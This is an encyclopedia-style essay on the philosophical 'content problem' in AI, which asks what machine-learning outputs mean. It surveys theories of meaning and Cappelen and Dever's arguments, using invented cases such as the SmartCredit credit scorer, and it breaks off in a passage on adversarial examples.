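# The content problem in AI: whether there are good grounds for saying what machine-learning systems mean

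## What content is, and why trained networks do not have it written in

The content problem, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is the question of what the outputs and inner workings of machine-learning systems mean, and what could make them mean it. People read these outputs as statements. A bank treats a number as a judgement of a customer's credit, and a doctor treats a percentage as the chance that a mole is malignant. Both assume that the number is about something. Cappelen and Dever (2021) named the problem in *Making AI Intelligible*, where they argued that people need to attribute contents to AI systems and are poorly placed to do so. Most of the ideas they drew on come from a century and a half of philosophy about language and the mind, and have little to do with computers.

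### Content and its vehicles

The content of a sentence, a signal or an internal state is what it is about and how it presents that thing as being. Cappelen and Dever illustrate what philosophers call aboutness, intentionality or representation by comparing a sock with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sentence is about a tower and a city, and it presents the tower as standing in the city. It is true if the tower does stand there, and it would be false if someone moved the tower to Lyon. Nothing that happens could make the sock false, because it is not about anything. Only something with content can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.

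Aboutness is an odd relation. Someone in Oslo who uses the word "Paris" refers to a city 1,555 kilometres away, and someone who uses the name "Emperor Kanmu" refers to a man who lived more than a thousand years ago. Sometimes the thing a thought is about does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts Roderick Chisholm's 1957 argument that aboutness therefore cannot be a physical relation. Water can stream down a hill only if there is a hill, but Billy can love Santa although there is no Santa. Much of the later work on content tries to show that the right kind of physical relation can account for aboutness.

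A vehicle is whatever carries a content, such as ink on paper, a spoken sound, or a pattern of firing in a brain or of numbers in a computer. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "La tour Eiffel est à Paris" are different vehicles with the same content, while the printed figure 550 can be a price, a house number or a credit score. So even a complete description of a vehicle may not determine its content.

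A semantic theory assigns contents to expressions; a metasemantic theory states the facts that give the expressions those contents. The difficulty with AI is mostly metasemantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference between the two with table manners. An anthropologist might describe a distant community's manners by sorting acts at the table into kinds. She might also ask how any set of rules comes to govern any group, which no such description will answer. Similarly, the claim that a credit score measures how creditworthy a customer is belongs to semantics. A metasemantic theory would explain why the score measures that rather than the customer's age, or nothing.

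### Mistakes, and the frog

A theory of content has to allow for error. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Philosophers write the resulting brain state as CAT. The target of that state is the paper, but its content is *cat*. This mismatch between target and content is misrepresentation. Many philosophers hold that something must be capable of misrepresenting to count as a genuine representation.

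Natural signs cannot be false. Smoke means fire only where there is a fire, and Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. If she turns out to have an allergy, her spots never meant measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has measles, and it is false when she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this contrast to distinguish natural meaning, which cannot generate falsehood, from the non-natural meaning of sentences and thoughts.

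Causal theories hold that a state is about dogs because dogs cause it. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of the modern discussion, gave the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a picture of Judy because she had the right causal part in producing it. The crudest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. If someone mistakes crumpled paper in the street for a cat, the paper has caused the state CAT, so CAT means *cat or crumpled paper* and the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor, the most persistent critic of causal theories and the author of one himself, made this famous as the disjunction problem. It also arises for a state that is supposed to mean *dog*, since foxes in bad light, a dose of LSD or a question about Fido can all cause it. One reply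 is that only causes under normal conditions count. That rules out the LSD and the bad light, but not the question about Fido, which is a normal thing to hear, or the image of the dog on the retina, which is a normal cause of the state whenever someone sees a dog.

Fodor illustrates the problem with a frog that snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving. He supposes, for simplicity, that in the frog's natural habitat these things are always flies. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and that state could mean *fly* or *small, dark, moving thing*. Both interpretations fit the frog's past encounters in that habitat equally well. But when the frog snaps at a dark pellet flicked by an experimenter, it has made a mistake only if the state means *fly*.

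### What might fix content

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state means depends on what it is for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because that is what natural selection favoured them for. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, and a representation can likewise be wrong and still have its content. Philosophers who hold such theories disagree about what the frog's state means. Ruth Millikan argues that it means *frog food*, because the prey-catching machinery that uses the state contributed to survival only when it brought in food. Karen Neander focuses instead on the system that produces the state. A frog's eye does not respond to nutritional value, so she argues that selection cannot have favoured it for doing so, and that the content is something like *small, dark, moving thing*. Fodor took this kind of indeterminacy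 as a reason to give up on functions. His opponents fairly reply that each theory gives a definite answer, but the choice between those answers then depends on something besides the bare idea of a function.

On a view of this kind, no machine would have content if only evolution could confer functions. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning and design can also confer functions. The test case is Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, accidentally created by a lightning strike. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents on its first day, but holds that it would acquire them as it learned from its successes and failures.

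Inferential-role theories instead hold that a state has its content because of the inferences that lead into it and out of it. Wallis discusses this approach as functional role semantics in *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. For example, to mean *and* by a word is to infer "P" from "P and Q", and "P and Q" from "P" together with "Q". Causal theories have trouble with "and" because it does not name anything that people could causally interact with. But on an inferential-role theory, contents are hard to share. If every inference counts, two people who disagree about whether dogs dream do not mean quite the same thing by "dog", and if only some count, the theory's defenders have to say which ones.

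Paul Grice explained the meaning of utterances by what speakers intend. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce some effect in an audience through their recognition of that intention. A driver who flashes her headlights to warn of a hazard means something by the flash, but she would mean nothing by a flicker caused by faulty wiring. Intentions already have content, however, so Grice's account explains the content of words by the content of minds, which it leaves unexplained. For a machine's output to have meaning on this account, either the machine or someone else must have the relevant intentions.

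The last family of theories starts from the interpreter. Davidson held that we make sense of a speaker by charity, assigning to her words and beliefs the contents that make her largely right and reasonable, given her situation. If she utters an unknown word whenever a rabbit runs past, "rabbit" is a better guess at its meaning than "teapot", because it makes her correct. This works best for creatures whose beliefs and reasons resemble the interpreter's. Cappelen and Dever note that Davidson concluded that nothing done by aliens too unlike us would count as language.

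The dispute between internalists and externalists cuts across these families. Internalists hold that what someone thinks or means depends only on what goes on inside that person, while externalists hold that it depends partly on history, surroundings or community. The standard argument for externalism comes from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O but another substance, XYZ. It is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. An Earthling and his double on Twin Earth both think of what they call "water" as a clear liquid that has no smell and quenches thirst. If each is given a glass of XYZ and says "This is water", the Earthling is wrong and his double is right. Their words therefore differ in meaning, although nothing inside the two men accounts for the difference.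 Saul Kripke had already argued that the reference of names depends in part on outside causes and history.

Externalism is not a settled view. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers counted themselves externalists. Causal theorists also disagree about which causes fix content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a recurring objection to all their attempts, including those that appeal to functions, that they risk presupposing the notion of meaning they were supposed to explain.

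### When designers chose the symbols

For several decades AI researchers could mostly ignore the content problem, because in symbolic AI, the dominant approach before neural networks, a designer decided in advance what each symbol would stand for. A program about toy blocks might contain the expression ON(A, B), which meant that block A was on block B because the designer had assigned it that meaning and written rules to match.

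When we can read a program's steps, they can also show why its output means what it does. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a short program that tests whether a number is prime. If the user enters 5009, the program divides it by every whole number from 2 to 5008 and checks each remainder. If any remainder were zero, the program would stop and print that the number is not prime. None is, so it prints "5009 is a prime number". A prime is a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The program checks for exactly that, and on Cappelen and Dever's account this is why its output means that 5009 is prime.

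They add in a footnote that the explanation assumes the symbol "%" in the code stands for taking a remainder. A fuller explanation would have to cover lower levels of the machine. The explanation also relies on the designer's purpose. Suppose a careless programmer starts the divisions at 3 instead of 2. Given the number 4, the program now tries only 3, finds a remainder of 1 and prints "4 is a prime number". Anyone would call this a bug and the output false. Yet the computation alone also fits a reading in which the program correctly reports that 4 has no divisor from 3 upwards except itself. This nine-line program therefore raises the disjunction problem again, and people settle it without noticing because they know what the program is for and can read English.

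Two well-known objections to symbolic AI concern a different problem. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces apt replies by following a rulebook for matching characters to characters. He concluded that manipulating symbols is not understanding. In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem of how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could be intrinsic to the system and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". For example, someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written only in that language just goes from one meaningless definition to the next. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to things through senses and movement, and philosophers have since restated his worry for neural networks as the vector grounding problem.

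The content problem is about what a system means, and something can have meaning without understanding anything. A stop sign means *stop*, even though it understands nothing and people gave it all its meaning. Someone who is certain that no machine is conscious can still wonder whether a credit score means anything, and if so, what. Cappelen and Dever decline to take up Searle's dispute.

### What training leaves out

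A neural network starts with no symbols for anything. Cappelen and Dever describe an invented credit-scoring system, SmartCredit, built from small units called neurons. Each neuron receives a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function to it and passes the result on. The neurons are arranged in ten layers of 128, and each feeds every neuron in the next layer, which makes about 150,000 connections. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how much of the signal gets through. If two neurons in one layer output 10 and 2, a neuron in the next layer that receives them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets an input of 9.2. A neighbouring neuron with the weights reversed gets 2.8. The last layer outputs the customer's score, a single number between 1 and 1000.

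The weights come from training. The programmers have millions of old cases, each of which pairs a person's financial, demographic and social-media history with a label, the credit score that a human assessor gave. They feed in a history and compare the network's output with the label. Suppose the assessor gave 700 and the network puts out 400. The error is commonly measured as the square of the difference, here 90,000. If a slight increase in one weight would bring the output to 401, the error would fall to 89,401, so the training procedure makes the increase. Calculus gives the right direction for all the weights at once. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that keeps the steps short. The procedure then repeats with the next case. After enough rounds, the outputs lie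 close to the assessors' scores, and the programmers hope they will be as accurate for new customers. Language models learn by much the same method at a vastly larger scale, with the next piece of a text as the label.

No one in this procedure decides what a weight or an intermediate number stands for. People know what the inputs are, such as a count of Twitter followers or an annual income, because they compiled them, and they know where the labels came from. The steps between the inputs and the output are only arithmetic. A neuron halfway down SmartCredit outputs 13,483 for a particular customer, and nothing in the code or files connects that number with late payments, income or anything else. Nothing in the starting program was about credit either. Trained on other examples, it could have come to estimate people's political affiliation or their favourite films.

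Engineers do call such numbers representations. An influential 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and others defined deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, as a kind of representation learning. Landau and Keren accept engineers' use of the word for an internal encoding that helps a model do its task, but they observe that engineers usually don't explain what fixes the encoding's content. Their example is the finding that large networks, even some trained on different kinds of data, come to arrange their inputs in similar patterns, so that items close together in one network are close together in another. This similarity does not show what a given state in either network is about, or which of its occurrences are mistakes.

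The same problem arises with the output, where the meaning looks most secure. SmartCredit's training rewarded agreement with human assessors, so its score might stand for how creditworthy a customer is, or for what an assessor would have written down, prejudices included. Both readings give the same score wherever the assessors judged well. But suppose an assessor marked down a reliable borrower because of her address, and the network learned to do the same. Its score is then wrong if it stands for creditworthiness and accurate if it stands for the assessor's judgment, though the network's weights are the same in either case.

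## The 2021 argument that AI has a content problem

*Making AI Intelligible* came out at the end of a period (roughly 2016 to 2020) when lenders, hospitals and courts adopted trained classifiers faster than anyone could explain what the classifiers did. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) lists decisions about bail, parole, diagnoses, loans and welfare claims among those that such systems were starting to support or take over. People often could not find out why a system had classified them as it had.

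Sometimes the obstacle was commercial secrecy. Cappelen and Dever mention the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged a Wisconsin prison sentence because the judge had consulted a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge in 2016. Disclosure would not have helped much with neural networks. As Zerilli points out, anyone who has the network can inspect every calculation in it, but the inputs interact in too many ways for a person to follow how the calculations add up to a decision. Even a complete mathematical description would not explain what the parts of the system do in producing its output. Zerilli, borrowing from the AI ethicist David Leslie, calls that a semantic explanation.

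Kim and Doshi-Velez's 2017 conference tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, used a medical example to show why this matters. In the 1990s a health-care project built models to predict patients' chances of dying, and one rule learned from the data was that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia. Doctors think asthmatics with pneumonia are in special danger and treat them aggressively, which would explain why fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have sent away the patients who most needed treatment. People caught the mistake because they could read the rule. A neural network trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern without containing a rule that doctors could object to.

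### Explanations in "understandable terms"

Researchers responded with explainable AI, a field that aims to make the decisions of such systems intelligible to people. The field grew quickly, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in five years. They expected European Union rules to require explanations of some automated decisions by 2018. They also found that researchers had little agreement about what interpretability was, and that much of the work relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

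Their definition of interpretability, based on the Merriam-Webster dictionary, is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Cappelen and Dever object, with some justification, that this does not say what understanding is, or what terms are. If terms are just words, a network that prints "high risk" on a screen already qualifies as interpretable, even if nobody knows what "high risk" means when the network prints it. If terms are words together with their meanings, someone has to explain how anything in the network came to have a meaning.

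This criticism is a little hard on the paper as a whole, however. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that a formal definition of explanation is elusive, and they propose to study explanation by experiment. In one of their suggested tests, people see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, which gives experimenters a way to measure understanding. They also suggest what terms an explanation could use. Its basic units, which they call "cognitive chunks", may be raw inputs or derived features, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels. But they describe derived features as having some semantic meaning to the expert, and Cappelen and Dever ask where that meaning comes from. The disjunction problem arises here too, since pictures of chairs usually show floors and tables as well. Later work in the field mostly did not pursue the question. *Towards falsifiable interpretability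 research* (2020) attributes Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper to a lack of consensus and rigour, but is more about how to do good experiments than about definitions.

Engineers were meanwhile arguing about theory too. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called machine learning "alchemy" in a speech accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that work well in practice but that nobody understands well. Hutson reported in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and his collaborators followed the speech in April 2018 with a paper giving examples and proposing remedies.

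The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before their theory, as telescopes came before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. Although neural networks had worked for years without mathematical guarantees, researchers had abandoned them for over a decade in favour of methods they could prove things about. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

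Rahimi and LeCun disagreed over how much it matters that nobody knows why the methods work. Cappelen and Dever recount the exchange, but their own concern is whether we know what the networks' outputs mean. Someone could know exactly why a training method produces accurate networks and still not know that.

### Lucie's three questions

In the book's main example, a bank refuses an imaginary applicant called Lucie a mortgage because SmartCredit, the invented scoring network, has given her 550. She has three questions:

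- What does 550 mean?
- What makes it mean that?
- Which other meaningful considerations led to the score?

The bank will probably answer the first question quickly, by telling her that 550 measures her creditworthiness and is too low. But she can then ask what makes the number a measure of creditworthiness and not of something else, whether it is something about SmartCredit, its training or the bank's use of it. Her last question is about the grounds for the score. In asking it, she assumes that something in the network stood for, say, her missed payments and counted against her.

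Most of the book is about the first two questions, especially what makes an output mean what it does. An answer to the third would have to build on that work, because a number inside the network can count against Lucie only if it is about something.

Cappelen and Dever write, "Without content, there are no reasons." A human loan officer might tell Lucie that she has changed jobs four times in two years. He can give her that reason without knowing anything about his own brain, and a neuroscientist who traced every signal in his brain would not have given her a better one by doing so. Likewise, an engineer who lists all the weights behind Lucie's score has told her what caused it, but has not given her a reason she could accept or dispute. So if explainable AI is supposed to supply reasons, it needs content.

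Cappelen and Dever rightly hedge the slogan in a footnote. Many philosophers think that reasons are facts. The fact that a bridge has collapsed is a reason to turn back, whether or not any driver knows about it. But the collapse can be a driver's own reason for turning back only if she is aware of it, which requires a mental state about the bridge. Lucie is asking for SmartCredit's reasons in this second sense, so facts about her finances that would justify a refusal don't help her if they played no part in the score.

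### The argument step by step

In their book, Cappelen and Dever do not present their case as a formal argument. Mścisławski (2022), in his review *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, complains that they never explicitly state why the link between AI outputs and human contents matters, so he has to piece the answer together. He also complains that they never say what they mean by content. That is a bit harsh, since they explain aboutness with examples, though they don't define it. The following is a reconstruction of their argument.

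1. Informing people, reasoning, deciding and planning all use items that can be true or false and can serve as reasons.
2. People use AI systems to inform, reason, decide and plan. They therefore need these systems to have contents.
3. A content attribution has good support only if something justifies it.
4. Developers present their products as saying things, but they have no theory that justifies this.
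5. So the content attributions that people now make to AI systems have poor support.

The conclusion is that the bank lacks good grounds for its interpretation of 550. That interpretation could still be correct, just as someone without a watch may guess the time correctly.

Cappelen and Dever argue that the bank would also be making a substantive claim, one that needs support, if it said that the score means nothing and that 550 is just a number that helps it make money. On Grice's account, SmartCredit's output has content only if its designers' intentions supply it, while on a teleosemantic account its training may be enough. The bank therefore can't deny that the score has content without taking a side in metasemantics.

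The bank refused someone a mortgage because of what it took a number to mean, so it can hardly claim that the number's lack of content is too obvious to need an argument. One could object that nobody needs a theory to deny that a sock is about anything, but the cases differ because nobody treats socks as reports.

### Which steps hold up

The claim that informing and planning use things that are true or false is not quite right. Smoke informs a forest ranger of a fire, but smoke is neither true nor false. Nor is a plan, though it can be good or bad, and carried out or not. Still, the conclusion the ranger draws from the smoke can be false, and a plan describes something to be done and usually depends on beliefs about the situation. So both activities involve content, even if not every item in them has a truth value. Cappelen and Dever themselves later allowed for contents without truth conditions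 in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). For example, a language model's outputs might express complicated constraints on probabilities.

The word "somewhere" is a problem for the second step. When the loan officer reads 550, he comes to believe that Lucie is a poor risk, and the content of that belief may be all the content the decision requires. On the evidence-only view, the score needs no more content than a thermometer reading. With some systems, no one forms a belief to act on. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where the system computes its output without human intervention and people may reasonably do without an explanation.

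Cappelen and Dever make a fairly modest claim about what contents would add. They argue that people who rely on AI presuppose that it can track features they care about, such as creditworthiness or cancer, and that sharing our concepts would go some way towards justifying this reliance. But tracking a feature is different from meaning something about it. The width of a tree's rings tracks past rainfall but is not a statement about rainfall. The second step is therefore most convincing where people treat the output as a statement, or as a reason they can give to someone like Lucie. Even if we need AI systems to have contents, that does not show that they do.

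Developers probably do lack a philosophical theory of content. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever report finding little or no contemporary philosophy in the main surveys of explainable AI. But the developers of a credit-scoring system can point out that they built the network to estimate creditworthiness, trained it on relevant cases and, if they were careful, checked its scores against later repayments. This amounts to a rough theory that purpose and performance together determine content.

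The theory is incomplete, because neither purpose nor performance is enough alone. Printing "km/h" on the dial of a thermometer does not make it a speedometer, whatever the manufacturer intended, and a score that predicts repayment will also predict many things that go along with repayment. Nobody in the industry had worked out how purpose and performance combine, or what happens when they conflict. But the industry did have a rough theory, and to that extent the fourth step overstates the case.

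### Meaning before metasemantics

The argument is weakest at the third step, the demand for justification, because the word "something" can be read in two ways. If ordinary evidence counts as justification, hardly anyone would disagree with the step. But then the lack of a theory does not show that current attributions are poorly supported, because developers might have ordinary evidence for them. To get from the fourth step to the conclusion, Cappelen and Dever need the justification to be a theory of what fixes content. But people attributed meanings to one another for many thousands of years before anyone had such a theory, and even three-year-olds do it well.

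People can also interpret the writing of strangers. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece. Shortly afterwards, archaeologists applied his sound values to a newly cleaned tablet. The values yielded Greek words for a tripod and for vessels with three handles, four handles and none, and drawings of those objects appeared beside the words. This was excellent evidence of what the signs meant, and no one had to settle what makes signs mean anything. LeCun's point about the telescope seems to apply here too, since the practice can be sound before anyone has a theory of it.

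Zerilli applies a version of this directly to machines. He draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Suppose a chess computer has 20 or 30 legal moves. If you assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, you can rank the moves from wisest to most foolish and expect it to choose one of the top four or so. Zerilli argues that an explanation in roughly this form is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided it tracks what the system does, even if it does not match the network's actual calculations. After all, judges and officials explain their own decisions in terms of beliefs and aims. On this approach, there are good grounds for attributing content to a system if doing so works, and a deeper theory is not required.

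Nikhil Mahant, reviewing *Making AI Intelligible* in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, takes its essential premise to be that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. If so, that appearance might count as support, with the burden of proof on skeptics to give a reason to distrust it, as when people trust their eyes.

The best reply has to be reconstructed, partly from what Cappelen and Dever say elsewhere. People can interpret each other without a theory because they have so much other evidence. They have similar bodies and needs, live in the same surroundings and notice many of the same things. Ventris could assume that the scribes were people keeping records of goods. Someone who misunderstands a neighbour will usually find out, because the neighbour corrects him or does something surprising. Most of this evidence is missing with SmartCredit. Cappelen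 and Dever note that the standard methods of interpreting strangers rely on beliefs and desires, rational action, or knowledge, while familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs. Even if SmartCredit printed "Lucie is high risk", they argue, it would take a controversial metasemantic argument to show that the output meant that Lucie is high risk.

So interpretation needs a theory only where the usual grounds for it are missing. Similarly, people can tell hot from cold by touch but need some physics to talk about the temperature of the sun. A partial theory can be enough. Anyone who says that SmartCredit's score means creditworthiness because of how the bank uses it, or because of what the designers trained it on, has already made a small metasemantic claim and can be asked to defend it.

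The reply succeeds for systems like SmartCredit but is weaker for a system that can hold a conversation and answer a request for clarification. It also has to allow for the ways in which AI is unlike a stranger. Cappelen and Dever concede that people made these systems to serve human desires, and that this may make something like ordinary interpretation possible.

The pneumonia rule is a good test because the ordinary evidence was plentiful. Suppose a network trained on those hospital records labels an asthmatic patient "low risk". The label may well be true if "risk" means her chance of dying given the care that such patients usually get, but it is false and dangerous if "risk" means her chance of dying without special care. Checking the network against more records from the same hospital would not show which meaning is right, since asthmatics there do tend to survive. The intentional stance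 would not decide it either. One interpreter could treat the network as rightly estimating the risk under usual care, and another could treat it as estimating the risk without that care and wrongly believing that asthma protects people, yet both would predict the same outputs. Zerilli could fairly say that a patient contesting her discharge need not care which interpreter is right, because on both readings her asthma was a bad reason to send her home. But the doctor deciding whether to believe the label does need to know, and she would have asked a colleague who called the patient low risk whether he meant with or without treatment.

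## Whether reliable tools can do without content

Many engineers would think the doctor's question about what "low risk" means is irrelevant. While working on their book, Cappelen and Dever talked to people who build machine-learning systems, some of them at the leading companies, and found them friendly but unconcerned with questions about meaning, which they treated as lunchtime entertainment at best. An engineer can reduce a mole classifier's errors without deciding whether it is "really" a mole classifier, much as mathematicians can work without deciding what numbers are. Cappelen and Dever gave this view to an invented engineer, Alfred, who argues with a philosopher for a chapter and retreats from one position to another.

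### Who does the saying

Alfred begins by calling it loose talk to say that a score of 550 means Lucie is a bad risk. He thinks the bank should pay attention to the number because reliable software produced it, not because it means anything. The philosopher replies with two cases in which a lot depended on what a program supposedly said. A doctor reported that SkinVision, a program that assesses photographs of moles, said a patient's mole was probably malignant, and he removed it. A judge cited Loomis's COMPAS score when sentencing him to prison. The philosopher asks whether the patient had surgery for no reason if the programs said nothing.

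This reply does little to show that reliable tools need content. A doctor who operates because of a high white-cell count has a good reason, though nobody thinks the count is a statement. Alfred's own answer is that the users supply all the meaning, since it was the doctor who said the mole was probably malignant and the judge who said Loomis was a high risk.

SkinVision had printed "Malignancy chance = 73%" before the doctor spoke, and the philosopher thinks it would be quite a coincidence if meaningless marks happened to match what the doctor went on to mean. Alfred replies that the designers labelled the output so that doctors would know what to say, and that they could instead have made the program draw a graph and taught doctors to read it. The philosopher answers that informative labels require information. Alfred accepts this, perhaps too quickly. The label "salt" on a jar is informative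 because someone wrote it, even though the salt itself means nothing.

Alfred then suggests that the output means what the programmer uses it to say. When a program prints "Hello World", the programmer is greeting the world, and SkinVision is likewise a roundabout way for its programmer to talk about moles. The philosopher imagines a perverse programmer who changes only the final message, so that SkinVision prints "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of "Malignancy chance = 73%". If the programmer's choice settles what the output means, SkinVision has become legal software that does its job very badly.

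Alfred protests that the system's training made it a medical detector and that changing the message could not alter that. Most people would probably agree, but he is now explaining what the system is about by its training rather than by what the programmer wanted to say. One might object that the printed sentence is about murder simply because it is in English, so the philosopher offers another version without words. A detector for self-driving cars flashes a red light at stop signs, and its programmer privately decides that the light signals giraffes but leaves the code alone. It would be odd to conclude from this decision that the car has a poor giraffe detector.

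Alfred faces a further difficulty in using the programmer's intentions to explain what SkinVision's printout indicates. Someone who writes a "Hello World" program knows what she is saying, but SkinVision's programmer has never seen this patient's mole and has no opinion about it. At most she intends doctors to believe whatever the printout indicates, which makes the explanation circular.

### Calculators, hammers and prods

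Alfred compares AI systems to a pocket calculator. Someone types 58 + 67 and reads off 125, and as long as the calculator works, nobody cares what it or its programmer is "really saying". The philosopher replies that an ordinary calculator has parts that represent numbers and operations, so its display plausibly means that the sum is 125. Alfred says he could build a calculator from a neural network and people would use it in the same way. The philosopher agrees, but only because he thinks that calculator would be about arithmetic too. He suggests that calling something a tool for getting mathematical results is already a disguised claim about content.

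A hammer is a better example for Alfred, since it is useful and means nothing. But people use a hammer to drive nails, not to find anything out, whereas SkinVision is an informational tool, which the doctor consults to learn something about the mole. The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't settle whether SkinVision's output means anything, because a thermometer is also an informational tool and people can learn from it without treating its mercury as a statement.

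Alfred's last position is that outputs only need to cause the right actions. He is building a program that beeps when a pedestrian is in the road. Once it is part of a self-driving car, all that will matter is that the car doesn't hit anyone. For now a human driver hears the beep, and Alfred cares only that she swerves, whatever she believes. Likewise, SkinVision only has to cause surgery in the right cases, and COMPAS severe sentences.

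The philosopher objects that a passenger has to tell the car to go to the airport, and the car's route has to depend on the content of her instruction. Alfred imagines a later car that consults her calendar and takes her where she ought to be, just as her immune system deals with germs without being told to. The philosopher then wonders why anyone should trust such a car. If it can change the categories it learned in training, and nobody can say what the new ones are, nobody can be confident that it is taking her to the right place.

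Alfred's position seems strongest for the finished car, where people can judge success by counting collisions. It is much weaker where someone has to combine an output with other things she knows. A doctor whose patient takes blood thinners has to weigh the danger of surgery against the danger of leaving the mole alone. A signal that just made her operate would not help her do this. She needs a probability, and she needs to know what it is a probability of. Alfred could still reply that her own belief about the mole supplies this.

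Cappelen and Dever say more than once that they have not refuted Alfred. The philosopher gets him to accept only that talk of content is no more dispensable for AI systems than for people, which he thinks is enough to make the subject worth exploring. Even this may concede too much. Cappelen and Dever say that we attribute contents to people because doing so makes sense of their complicated behaviour, but a detector that flashes one red light has hardly any.

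### Outputs as evidence

At the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever admit that they wrote the dialogue to suit themselves, and that Alfred should have talked about evidence and taken what they call the No-Content-Just-Evidence view. For example, engineers might train a network on photographs that people have labelled as showing a stop sign or not. On this view, once the network is reliable, a driver can treat its flashing light as evidence of a stop sign and come to believe there is one, even though the light has no content about stop signs or anything else.

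Suppose a car's camera takes 10,000 pictures, of which 200 show a stop sign. The light flashes for 196 of those 200 (98%) and for 98 of the other 9,800 (1%), so two-thirds of the 294 flashes come from stop signs. A driver who sees a flash should therefore think a stop sign is about twice as likely as not, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the light means.

The same reasoning applies to SkinVision, even though its output is in words. Suppose that 60% of the moles for which it printed "73%" turned out to be malignant. A doctor with those figures should take the printout as a sign of a 60% chance. On the evidence-only view, the printout is no more false than a blue square would be. But if it means what it seems to mean, it overstates the danger. A doctor who knows the track record can ignore this difference, but one who has only the words will probably believe that the chance is 73%.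 The evidence-only view therefore describes how a careful statistician would use the program better than it describes how most people use it.

### What the detector detects

Cappelen and Dever raise a different objection: they doubt that anyone is entitled to call the network a reliable stop-sign detector. Training shows only that it responds to some structural property of photographs, which they call S. Most of the training photographs with stop signs have S, and most of the others lack it. S is presumably some very complicated relation among pixel values that no human could grasp. They note that two networks trained on the same photographs can disagree about new ones, so the two must be detecting different properties. They therefore question whether we have reason to expect the next photograph of a stop sign to have S.

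Cappelen and Dever support this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A few bits of coloured tape on a sign may be enough, or changes to the pixels too faint for people to notice. In such cases S and stop signs no longer occur together. They conclude that the match between the two in the training photographs was a coincidence, and that a coincidence gives no reason to rely on the network in new cases.

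The argument leaves out an ordinary step in machine learning. Engineers set aside some labelled photographs during training and then test the network on them. Suppose it is tested on 1,000 photographs, a random sample of those it will be used on, and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. So the error rate is almost certainly below 1%, whatever S is.

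It also seems wrong to call the match a coincidence. Stop signs cause patterns of light in cameras. If S is one of those patterns, a causal chain runs from the sign through S to the flashing light. Similarly, a mercury thermometer responds directly to the volume of the mercury but is still a good guide to temperature.

But passing a test on new photographs is evidence of reliability only on similar photographs. Networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that accompany the target in the available data but not everywhere. If every stop sign in the collection stands beside a white line, the network may respond to the line. It will then pass a test on other photographs from the collection but report stop signs in a car park that has white lines but no signs. The rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia was such a shortcut, since it held only while hospitals gave asthmatics extra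 care. A weaker form of Cappelen and Dever's worry therefore still applies. A detector is reliable only under some conditions, and people who don't know what S is will find it hard to say what those conditions are.

They also point out that "misclassification" is an awkward word here. A network that flashes whenever a photograph has S makes a mistake only if its job was to detect stop signs. But someone who holds the evidence-only view can say that detecting stop signs is the user's goal, not the network's. A flash can mislead a driver who cares about stop signs without being false, just as smoke can mislead a forest ranger.

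### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers have tried to find out what networks respond to when adversarial images fool them. The best-known account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. When there are two classes, with labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

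E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

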